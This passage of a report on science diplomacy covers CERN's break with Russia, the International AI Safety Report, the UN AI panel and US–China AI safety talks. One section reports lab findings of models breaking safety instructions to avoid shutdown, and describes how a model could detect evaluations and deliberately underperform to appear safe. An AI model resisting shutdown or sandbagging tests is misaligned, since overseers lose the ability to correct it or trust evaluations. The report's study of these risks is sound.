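The CERN Council, where member governments are represented, suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022. World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* quotes the Council's resolutions, which also stopped transfers of money, materials and staff in both directions. In June, CERN (2022) said it intended to end its cooperation agreement with Russia when the current term expired, but would keep watching events in Ukraine.

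CERN's agreements with Russia and Belarus ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave at least six months' written notice. In December 2023, the CERN Council confirmed that it would end them, on 27 June 2024 for Belarus, which had helped Russia invade Ukraine, and on 30 November 2024 for Russia (CERN, 2023).

The decision affected several hundred scientists who worked at CERN through Russian institutes. They had already lost some recognition in spring 2023, when the experimental teams stopped naming Russian institutes in the author lists of their papers. CERN kept working with Russian scientists employed by institutes elsewhere, which spared people who had already left Russia. Those who could not move, perhaps because of their families, lost their place whatever they thought of the war.

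CERN also kept its ties with one laboratory on Russian soil, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow. The institute belongs to a group of countries, so it has a separate agreement with CERN. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes this exception as a source of hope and controversy.

As in the Arctic, governments made a political choice. The legal and payment barriers followed from it, because the Council had stopped the exchange of money and materials and chosen to let the agreements lapse.

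### Who held the evidence

The damage in each case depended heavily on where the evidence was:

| Body | Evidence it needed | Who held it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGO | Early patient sequences, tests on farmed animals, laboratory records | Almost entirely China | Could not establish the origin |
| Arctic Council | Environmental measurements from the whole region | Eight countries, with Russia covering the largest area | Work continued with gaps and delays |
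| CERN | Records of particle collisions | CERN | Experiments continued with fewer partners |

CERN lost skilled people, but its particle collisions happen in its own tunnel near Geneva. The Arctic Council has partial substitutes for Russian data. Satellites can track sea ice along the Siberian coast, but scientists need instruments in the ground to measure deep permafrost temperatures.

SAGO had almost no substitutes for data from China. Bats in Laos and stored blood in Europe offered clues, but the early patients, the market and its suppliers were all in China. Seismologists can detect a nuclear test from stations in other countries, but the first infections in an outbreak may leave no trace outside the place where they happen.

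SAGO also shows that contact between scientists can achieve little without evidence. Its members included a Chinese scientist, and researchers from Chinese state institutes gave it presentations, but it never received the records it needed most. CERN, by contrast, cut all formal ties with Russian institutes and still collected the data it needed.

### The arguments over cutting ties

Supporters of the cuts argue first from principle. Governments founded CERN after the Second World War to bring countries together for peaceful research. In a 2022 statement reposted by VOAL, CERN's member states argued that one country's aggression against another went against those values. Fabiola Gianotti, then the laboratory's director-general, said in a statement reported by Courthouse News that the Council's decision confirmed its strong condemnation of the invasion while "leaving the door ajar" for future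 collaboration.

Solidarity with Ukraine is another argument for cutting ties with Russian institutes. Ukraine is an associate member of CERN, and if ties had continued, its physicists would have had to work as usual with institutes run by the state attacking them. In March 2022 the heads of many Russian universities signed a public letter supporting the war, which made it harder to treat such institutions as neutral.

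The security argument for cutting ties is that joint research can pass useful skills and equipment to an enemy's armed forces. This argument is stronger for advanced electronics and computing, which have obvious military uses, than for seabird counts, which have very few. Ukrainian critics of the Dubna exception argue that the institute has links to Russia's arms industry.

Opponents of the Arctic pause emphasise the lost science. The Belfer Center's *Arctic Geopolitics, Security, and Governance* points out that the council could no longer hold the strategic discussions needed to coordinate its climate research with the IPCC's. The pause also followed two years of reduced activity during the pandemic. Much of this loss falls on people in the Arctic, including Indigenous communities that had no part in the decision.

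Russian officials, who have an obvious interest in ending their country's isolation, make a similar case. Vladislav Maslennikov, Russia's senior Arctic official, said that the freeze was seriously harming the council's effectiveness and authority, according to Sputnik's *West's Actions Seriously Harm Arctic Council* (2026). Vedomosti's *МИД описал позицию стран НАТО по работе в Арктическом совете с Россией* (2026) reports that he also warned that growing NATO military activity in the region was raising the risk of accidental escalation, and that he thought it logical for Russia to do more with China and India instead. If that happens, Russian scientists may be less interested in resuming work with their former Western partners.

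The CERN Council and the seven Arctic governments mostly described the cuts as a way to condemn the invasion and refuse normal relations, which they achieved as soon as they acted. The cuts have had no visible effect on Russia's willingness to end the war. It is harder to judge how long condemnation justifies the continuing harm to research. The case for cutting ties is stronger at CERN than in Arctic monitoring. CERN could collect its data without Russia, and its technology raises more security concerns, while Russian measurements in the Arctic are difficult to replace and have little military use.

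How scientific ties are cut also affects how easily they can be restored. The seven other Arctic Council governments paused their own participation and left Russia's membership intact, so 17 months later all eight could agree on a way to resume work. CERN's agreement with Russia has expired, so the two sides would have to negotiate a new one.

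## International scientific reports on AI, 2023–2026

Like the WHO's COVID-19 group, scientists who assess AI depend on evidence that others hold, in this case mostly private companies. A few firms in the United States and China build the most capable models and largely decide what to publish about them.

Two international assessment panels review what is publicly known about AI. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which is organised by the British government and concentrates on the risks of the most capable models. The other, a United Nations panel, covers subjects from crop forecasting to loss of human control over AI. Unlike the IPCC, neither panel asks governments to approve its text.

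### The report that began at Bletchley

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the attending governments agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chaired the report. Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provided the staff.

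An interim version of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The reports cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different kinds of task. They summarise research on what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to reduce those risks, but do not recommend policies.

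Each participating government nominates an adviser, as do the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Advisers, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups comment on drafts, and the writers decide which comments to accept. Unlike an IPCC delegate, an adviser to the Safety Report can object to a sentence but cannot hold it up.

It is unclear whether the advisers take part as individuals or as representatives of their governments. China's nominee for the first edition, Yi Zeng, came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while the American nominee, Saif Khan, worked at the Department of Commerce. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) calls Australia's nominee the country's "representative". That implies more than taking part in a personal capacity, although no adviser can commit a government to anything.

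Under this arrangement, governments commit to little by joining, and the authors have a lot of freedom. A government that nominates an adviser can also dismiss the findings later without contradicting itself, unlike a government that has approved an IPCC summary.

Keeping up with AI has been difficult from the start. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) needed an added note about events after the writing ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication the next month, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than any earlier model's. On one test of abstract reasoning, o3 reached a level that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach.

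The team then began publishing short updates between editions. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered new capabilities, and the November update (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards.

The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrowed its subject to "emerging risks", those that arise with the most capable systems. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to complement the new UN panel's work.

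### Thirty countries, then 29

Thirty countries nominated advisers for the first full edition. The 2026 edition refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that includes the EU, the UN and the OECD, but it lists only 29 countries. The United States is the one missing, and Bengio confirmed that its government had declined to back the report.

The November 2025 update still counted 30 countries on the panel for the next edition, so the United States probably dropped out between then and early February 2026. In the same period, the Trump administration ordered the country to leave the IPCC and other bodies, which suggests but does not prove a common motive.

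The loss made little difference to who wrote the report. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write the 2026 report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. But there was no longer an American official who had read the drafts and could explain the findings to colleagues in Washington.

China's government remained involved, and two scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, served as senior advisers to both full editions. Chinese companies were less involved. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, reviewed the 2025 edition. The list of company reviewers for 2026 includes the main American developers but none from mainland China, so the authors apparently had no comments from Chinese developers that year.

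### A panel inside the United Nations

The UN panel began with an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023. Its members spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that governments needed a common factual basis (Minkara, 2026). Governments accepted the idea in September 2024. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote.

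The United States let the AI resolution pass without a vote, though it could have demanded one. That same morning it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and was the only country to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets these rules:

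- Forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer.
- The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them.
- Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.
- One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.
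- The panel reviews existing research and publishes one report a year, plus shorter briefs when it thinks they are needed.
- Military AI is outside its remit.
- It depends on existing UN staff and voluntary donations.

By the time the General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, the United States had hardened its position. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote. The Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

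The objection was to the UN's authority over AI and could hardly have been to the panel's science, since the panel had not yet met. Ukraine supported the panel but complained about one member. Its delegate said the expert Russia had nominated had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain's delegate asked the members to agree on procedures for handling evidence and disagreements and to publish them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

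The rule that members serve in a personal capacity allowed two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, to take their seats despite their government's vote. The Chinese members are Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, and Haitao Song, who runs an AI institute in Shanghai. Members' nationalities do not always match where they work. Hoda Heidari, whom the panel lists under Iran, was at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh when she helped write the 2025 Safety Report.

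| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | British government, with Mila | UN secretariat |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members through the General Assembly |
| Who decides the text | Chair and writers | The 40 members |
| Subject | Risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
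| US government | Nominated an adviser for 2025 but not 2026 | Voted against the appointments |
| Chinese government | Nominated advisers for both editions | Voted for the appointments |

### Forty authors and six weeks

The panel first met in March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July. At a United Nations briefing that day, Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half, using figures through May.

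The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the text as a "broad consensus", which no member has to endorse in every detail. Ressa called it the minimum on which all 40 members agreed. The written rule is the safer guide, and under it a reader cannot tell whether any particular member, such as the Russian or one of the Chinese scientists, accepted a given sentence. The panel is also meant to record scientific disagreements. It listed subjects on which the evidence is too weak for a firm conclusion, such as the effect of AI on jobs, but printed no minority opinions.

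Bengio told reporters that people who had watched governments argue over IPCC summaries advised the panel to keep science and policy separate. The panel avoided those arguments, and 40 people wrote a report in a few months, whereas an IPCC working group would take years.

Working quickly had drawbacks. The authors did not rate their confidence in each finding on a fixed scale, as IPCC authors do, and they left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication. In the summary they wrote that more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the main text, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940 and the claim is only about the United States. The error is unrelated to AI safety, but outside review would probably have caught it.

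### What the panel found on control and deception

The panel's strongest warnings are about *agents*, AI systems that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. Its members wrote that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems, and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, models had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

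The panel defined deception as systematically misleading people or other agents about a system's knowledge, plans or capabilities. Deception is a particular problem for evaluations, the structured tests that developers and governments use to find out what a model can do or how it behaves. Some models can detect when they are being tested. A model that can also deceive might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, so that evaluators judge it safe, and then use those abilities after release. The panel thought a model might do this on a person's instructions or on its own.

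Researchers can look for such behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but that text may not reflect how the model reached the answer. They can also train a second program to recognise dishonesty from the model's internal activity, though outsiders can do this only if the company agrees to give them access to the inside of the model.

The Safety Report had reached similar conclusions in February. It reported that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. But the two reports are far from independent, so their agreement adds little to the evidence in either. Bengio led both, at least four other panel members had advised on or helped write the Safety Report, and the panel cites it repeatedly.

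The panel cites less recent evidence on this subject than its wording suggests. It does cite a 2025 study of whether models recognise tests. But its source for the claim that deception is increasingly common in practice is a 2024 survey, and one passage on the lack of reliable control methods cites only a 2015 paper. The findings may well be right, and the Safety Report discusses them at greater length.

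The panel's finding that control of advanced AI is an unsolved problem matters more because scientists from the United States, China, Russia and 34 other countries signed the report. Although the panel's consensus rule is loose, the report gives officials in rival countries a common text to cite.

### Geneva, Washington and Beijing

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments did not have to accept or reject it. The two diplomats who chaired the dialogue were responsible for summarizing the discussion, so nobody had to negotiate a response to the findings.

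Many governments had come mainly for capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop their own skills, computing power and institutions. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

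Later that week the UN launched a separate commission on the benefits of AI, with heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an open letter objecting that the commission had no members from civil society or universities. Signatories included Sonia Livingstone, who sits on the scientific panel.

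The US government objected before the panel had published a report, and nothing in the panel's design could easily address that objection. Leaving out policy recommendations may reassure a government that fears regulation, but not one that thinks the UN should not be working on AI at all.

The Chinese reception was friendlier. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quoted Bengio's warning that science could not rule out catastrophic harm from AI. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai called the report a positive and pragmatic start. The university's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praised the report for paying attention to poorer countries and for crediting Chinese developers with models that anyone can download. It also noted that the panel's donors were Germany,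 Japan, Spain and an American foundation, the Omidyar Network.

China's delegate had asked the panel in February to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Chinese officials therefore had other reasons to welcome the report, and their support for the panel does not show that they accept the findings on control.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, in time for a second dialogue in New York, which the panel's *Preliminary Report* page dates to May. The chairs of that dialogue will also consult governments and try to agree on priorities for international AI governance. After September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues, as part of a wider review of UN digital policy. By then, the panel may have published only one full report.

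### Data, unreleased models and time

The UN panel has a mandate to review existing research, but neither it nor the Safety Report can require companies or governments to provide new data. OpenAI and other developers comment on drafts of the Safety Report and may volunteer information or withhold it.

Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some laws require disclosures, but the UN panel wrote that assurance of safety otherwise depends largely on "developer goodwill".

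Models that have not been released publicly are the hardest to assess. When Bengio wrote the note about o3, the public knew its test scores but nothing about how it performed in real use. The UN panel had the same difficulty with Mythos, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at finding security flaws. In a long box, the panel described how Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, but relied mostly on Anthropic's own publications. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supplied a partial check. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after it began using the new models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

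At the July briefing, Bengio said such models matter so much because companies use internal versions, which nobody else has, to write the code for the next generation. The models that would show most clearly where the technology is going may therefore be ones neither body can examine.

Time is the other constraint. In February 2026, the Safety Report said that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In July, the UN panel cited research showing that the length of such tasks had been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports.

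Both bodies can write quickly when they have to. The UN panel needed about six weeks, and the Safety Report's two updates came out a month apart. But the authors can only summarise existing research. Bengio said studies of AI and jobs usually take one or two years, by which time the models have changed.

Governments often have to decide before the next annual assessment comes out. At the briefing, an Al Jazeera reporter said the US government had withdrawn two models, Mythos and Fable 5, and had restored access only the night before. The reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that the panel did not make recommendations. Even if it did, its annual assessment would be of little use to an official who had to decide that week whether to block a model.

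### Should an assessment be broad or narrow?

Most countries do not build advanced AI models and have no prospect of doing so soon. Their governments want to know whether AI will help their clinics and farms, how it will affect jobs and how much they will depend on foreign suppliers. A scientifically excellent report that ignored these questions might still go unread, as the Global Biodiversity Assessment largely did. The UN panel cites an estimate that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions of AI governance, and a report that covers these questions gives them a reason to join.

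Breadth can also improve the evidence on safety. The panel reports that models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data than in English. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, translation software turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Researchers who test mainly in English could easily miss both problems.

The argument for a narrow remit is partly about page space and expertise. The panel's main text is about 35 pages and also covers school tutoring, electronic waste, election deepfakes and AI companions. Control and deception get a few paragraphs, spread across several places. The panel's list of possible subjects for its shorter briefs includes child safety, the environment, financial markets and space, but not control.

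A broad panel may also soften its most disputed findings. Ressa told reporters that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested claims need the most evidence and negotiation. This is a sensible way to avoid alarmism, but it could delay a warning about a new danger, because the evidence is usually thin at first.

The Safety Report's section on loss of control shrank from about ten pages in the 2025 edition to eight in the 2026 one, so narrowing the report did not give the topic more room, although the 2026 edition is much shorter overall. The United States left the narrow report and opposed the broad panel, while China supported both, so scope does not seem to have decided either government's position.

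The narrow report is still the better model for assessing evidence on control and deception. This requires specialists who can judge a disputed experiment, and they are more likely to judge it well if they do not also have to agree on farming and school policy. The UN panel is better placed to get the results to governments that would not otherwise see them.

The UN panel and the Safety Report could work together more closely. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Finlay, who helped lead the Geneva session on safe AI, calls for connecting the panel with the Safety Report and with an international network of institutes that evaluate AI. The link to the institutes would probably help most, because they can run their own tests, whereas both reports have to wait for someone else's results.

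## Contact between the United States and China on AI safety, 2023–2026

Companies in the United States and China hold much of the evidence missing from the two international reports on AI. Direct contact between the two countries could help them share some of it. Contact has increased since 2023, first among scientists and later between governments, but in most of these exchanges each side has only explained its views.

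This contact has taken place while the two countries compete over technology. The US government restricts sales of advanced computer chips to China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes these export controls as explicitly designed to protect an American advantage in AI.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

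Four computer scientists convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The meeting probably took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, which is the location given in the organisers' own record, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, places it at Bletchley Park, where the first AI summit was about to open.

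The group has met five times and issued a statement each time:

| Meeting | Main subject | What the statement called for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of advanced AI | Developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety; immediate shutdown of systems that cross agreed limits |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" | No AI that can copy or improve itself unaided, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
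| Venice, September 2024 | Preparing for emergencies | An international body linking national safety authorities; funds for research on safety and on checking developers' claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI systems | Compulsory safety testing; red lines that outsiders can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Testing before release; shared warnings of attacks; screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA |

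The Chinese signatories have included Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who works on AI governance. The head of the AI developer Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate based in Canada, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. Nobody from OpenAI or Google appears on the lists for the first four meetings, so some of the companies with the most evidence were apparently absent.

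These are Track II talks that officials join at the end. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. A group of policymakers joined them in Venice, but the organisers recorded no comparable meeting with senior American officials. Pugwash had a similar imbalance in access to leaders.

The discussions were partly technical. In Beijing the scientists compared research agendas, and the Shanghai statement gave examples of AI systems undermining their creators' efforts to control them. Nothing in the organisers' accounts indicates that either side brought unpublished test results. The participants seem to have agreed on how to interpret evidence already available to both sides.

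The statement from the London meeting concentrated on criminals, terrorists and lone attackers, whereas earlier statements had concentrated on AI escaping human control. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the full text. The signatories predicted that within a year, groups with minimal capacity would have some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and asked leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models and to share signs of AI-enabled attacks across borders. Both governments probably find it easier to discuss a threat from third parties, because neither has to admit that its own companies are the danger.

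The official Chinese translation of the London statement also gives different figures from the English version. The English warns that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The discrepancy does little harm in an appeal to governments, but a similar one in a testing standard could cause the kind of trouble that mismatched instrument specifications caused in 1959.

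Zhang said in 2024 that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference when making policy and regulations, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). But he helped found the dialogues, and he gave no example. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) contains one possible example. It quotes Chinese technical requirements from 2024 for AI providers to be cautious about models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. The wording is close to the Beijing red lines, but it could have come from Chinese researchers, who had been publishing similar warnings since at least 2020.

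### What the dialogues took from Pugwash

Gardels, whose institute hosted the Venice meeting, presents IDAIS as an exchange in the tradition of Pugwash. He credits Pugwash with influencing several treaties, including the one on missile defence, which is more than the evidence supports. The signatories in Beijing made the vaguer claim that scientific and governmental coordination had helped avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War.

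The organisers also borrowed methods from earlier diplomacy. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws advice for organisers from research on Track II diplomacy and comparable past events. Fynn Heide went on to co-found the Safe AI Forum, which now runs IDAIS. The forum began inside the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

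IDAIS and Pugwash have some features in common. Participants attend in a personal capacity, and the same four convenors have taken part in all five IDAIS meetings, which gives IDAIS some of the continuity that Pugwash got from its Continuing Committee. Chinese institutions have helped host the meetings in China, so neither side always has to travel.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have published a signed statement after every meeting, whereas Paul Doty's American–Soviet study group issued none. The statements give officials something to read, which matters if few of them attend. But finishing a text in two or three days leaves less time to discuss objections and doubts. A smaller group that met between the large conferences and published nothing could have more time for them.

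Other private contact between the two countries continues. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University to compare how each country regulates the most advanced AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

### Papers written together

Joint research is the clearest example of technical evidence passing between the two countries, because co-authors normally have to share methods and results. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often co-wrote AI safety papers with Americans, and it was still first in the latest complete data.

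Those data end in 2022, before the first IDAIS meeting, because Bucknall and colleagues left out the incomplete figures for 2023 and 2024. The ranking is also a poor guide to the overall amount of joint work. American researchers wrote a large majority of their safety papers without a foreign co-author. A paper with Chinese and British co-authors counts once for each country, so the national figures can't simply be added.

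The collaboration is partly a result of where researchers come from. Wasil and Durgin cite an estimate that in 2022, 26% of the world's top AI researchers came from China and 28% from the United States. Companies helped too. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced "deep residual nets", a way of building much deeper neural networks. Researchers around the world adopted the method.

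Sanctions have begun to interfere with this openness. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* reports that US sanctions led NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, to refuse papers from certain Chinese scholars for its 2026 meeting and bar them from reviewing. The China Association for Science and Technology and several other Chinese scientific bodies then shunned the conference. Weeks later, 16 Chinese societies issued a joint appeal against "academic barriers" and "exclusive 'small circles'".

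Even without sanctions, joint papers would leave a large gap, because university researchers usually cannot see companies' tests of unreleased models. Even companies in the same country have trouble arranging to test each other's released models. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models. An exchange between American and Chinese companies would presumably be much harder to arrange.

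### The safety institutes and their Chinese counterpart

Government institutes might fill part of this gap because they can run their own evaluations. Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as technical government bodies that have no regulatory powers and mainly test advanced models. By October 2024, seven jurisdictions had similar bodies.

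Several of these governments agreed to form an international network to share information about what models can do and what risks they pose. China was not part of the agreement. A "Chinese AI Safety Network" existed in 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found that it had little government involvement, and they could not tell whether its listed projects were its own or work its members would have done anyway.

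Joint testing is the most useful thing AI safety institutes can do together, because two institutes that test the same model can find out whether different results come from the model or from how each ran the test. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish *coordination*, in which parties state shared goals and pursue them separately, from *collaboration*, in which they do the work together. Their example of coordination is a ministerial declaration at the Seoul summit, and their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British institutes. They give no comparable example involving the American and Chinese governments, whose cooperation they describe as much more limited than that of academics or companies.

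In February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris, Chinese institutions including Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*). In Chinese, it is called a research network, and "development" comes before "safety" in the name. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats the launch as evidence that China was talking more concretely about catastrophic risks, and notes that the association describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes.

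The Western bodies were changing in the other direction. By June 2025 the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by December the international network had also dropped "safety" from its name. China Focus links these changes to a wider American shift from managing shared risks towards competition. The institutes can continue their technical work under new names, and American officials may find "standards" easier to defend at home, but the changes make the institutes' common purpose less obvious to outsiders.

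Some Chinese specialists want closer links. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a Chinese standards group whose vice-chairs come from several state technical bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. To accept a Chinese result, an American institute would need to know how the test worked and be able to repeat it. The ministry's involvement gives the group official weight but may make foreign institutes warier of sharing tests with it.

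For now, specialists from both groups of countries can meet in Singapore, which held its second international scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists people from Fudan, Huawei and Japan's safety institute among its contributors. The exchange was meant to encourage investment in safety research. It could help laboratories decide what to study, a more limited form of cooperation than testing a model together.

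### Official talks, 2023–2026

The American and Chinese governments began with declarations. Both signed the statement on AI risks at Bletchley in November 2023, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit that year. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American-led UN resolution on safe AI, as *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) recounts.

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, and a Tsinghua centre had run an unofficial dialogue between experts on AI and national security since 2019. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits this dialogue with laying some of the groundwork for the Geneva talks, and describes the talks as focused on military uses. The delegations were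 not thought to have discussed decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and a Chinese government summary included the same point. American officials had been trying for months to overcome China's reluctance to discuss nuclear arms. Bucknall and colleagues write that the leaders also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. Their description goes further than the White House wording that Asia Financial quotes. The agreement was a statement of principle and gave neither side any way to check the other's systems.

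In July 2025 the Trump administration published a plan for American dominance in AI, and days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a competing global framework for governing AI. Official interest in talks revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic released its Mythos model to selected organisations. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing that May to start new talks on AI safety.

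The US government seems more willing to discuss AI with China than to give the UN a role. It voted against the UN panel's appointments in February. In July it sent a White House adviser to the UN dialogue in Geneva, but she emphasised AI adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led preparations for the next summit, at the White House in September 2026. At a meeting in New York with Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, he proposed that the two countries notify each other of serious AI incidents. On the morning he received Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human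 control of AI.

At the summit, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a separate channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The two sides used different names for it. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "AI" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". But the Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

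Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke afterwards of the need for "joint guardrails", a noticeable change from September, but gave no details. In a television interview the next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this and the account from China's state news agency, which quoted Xi as saying that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

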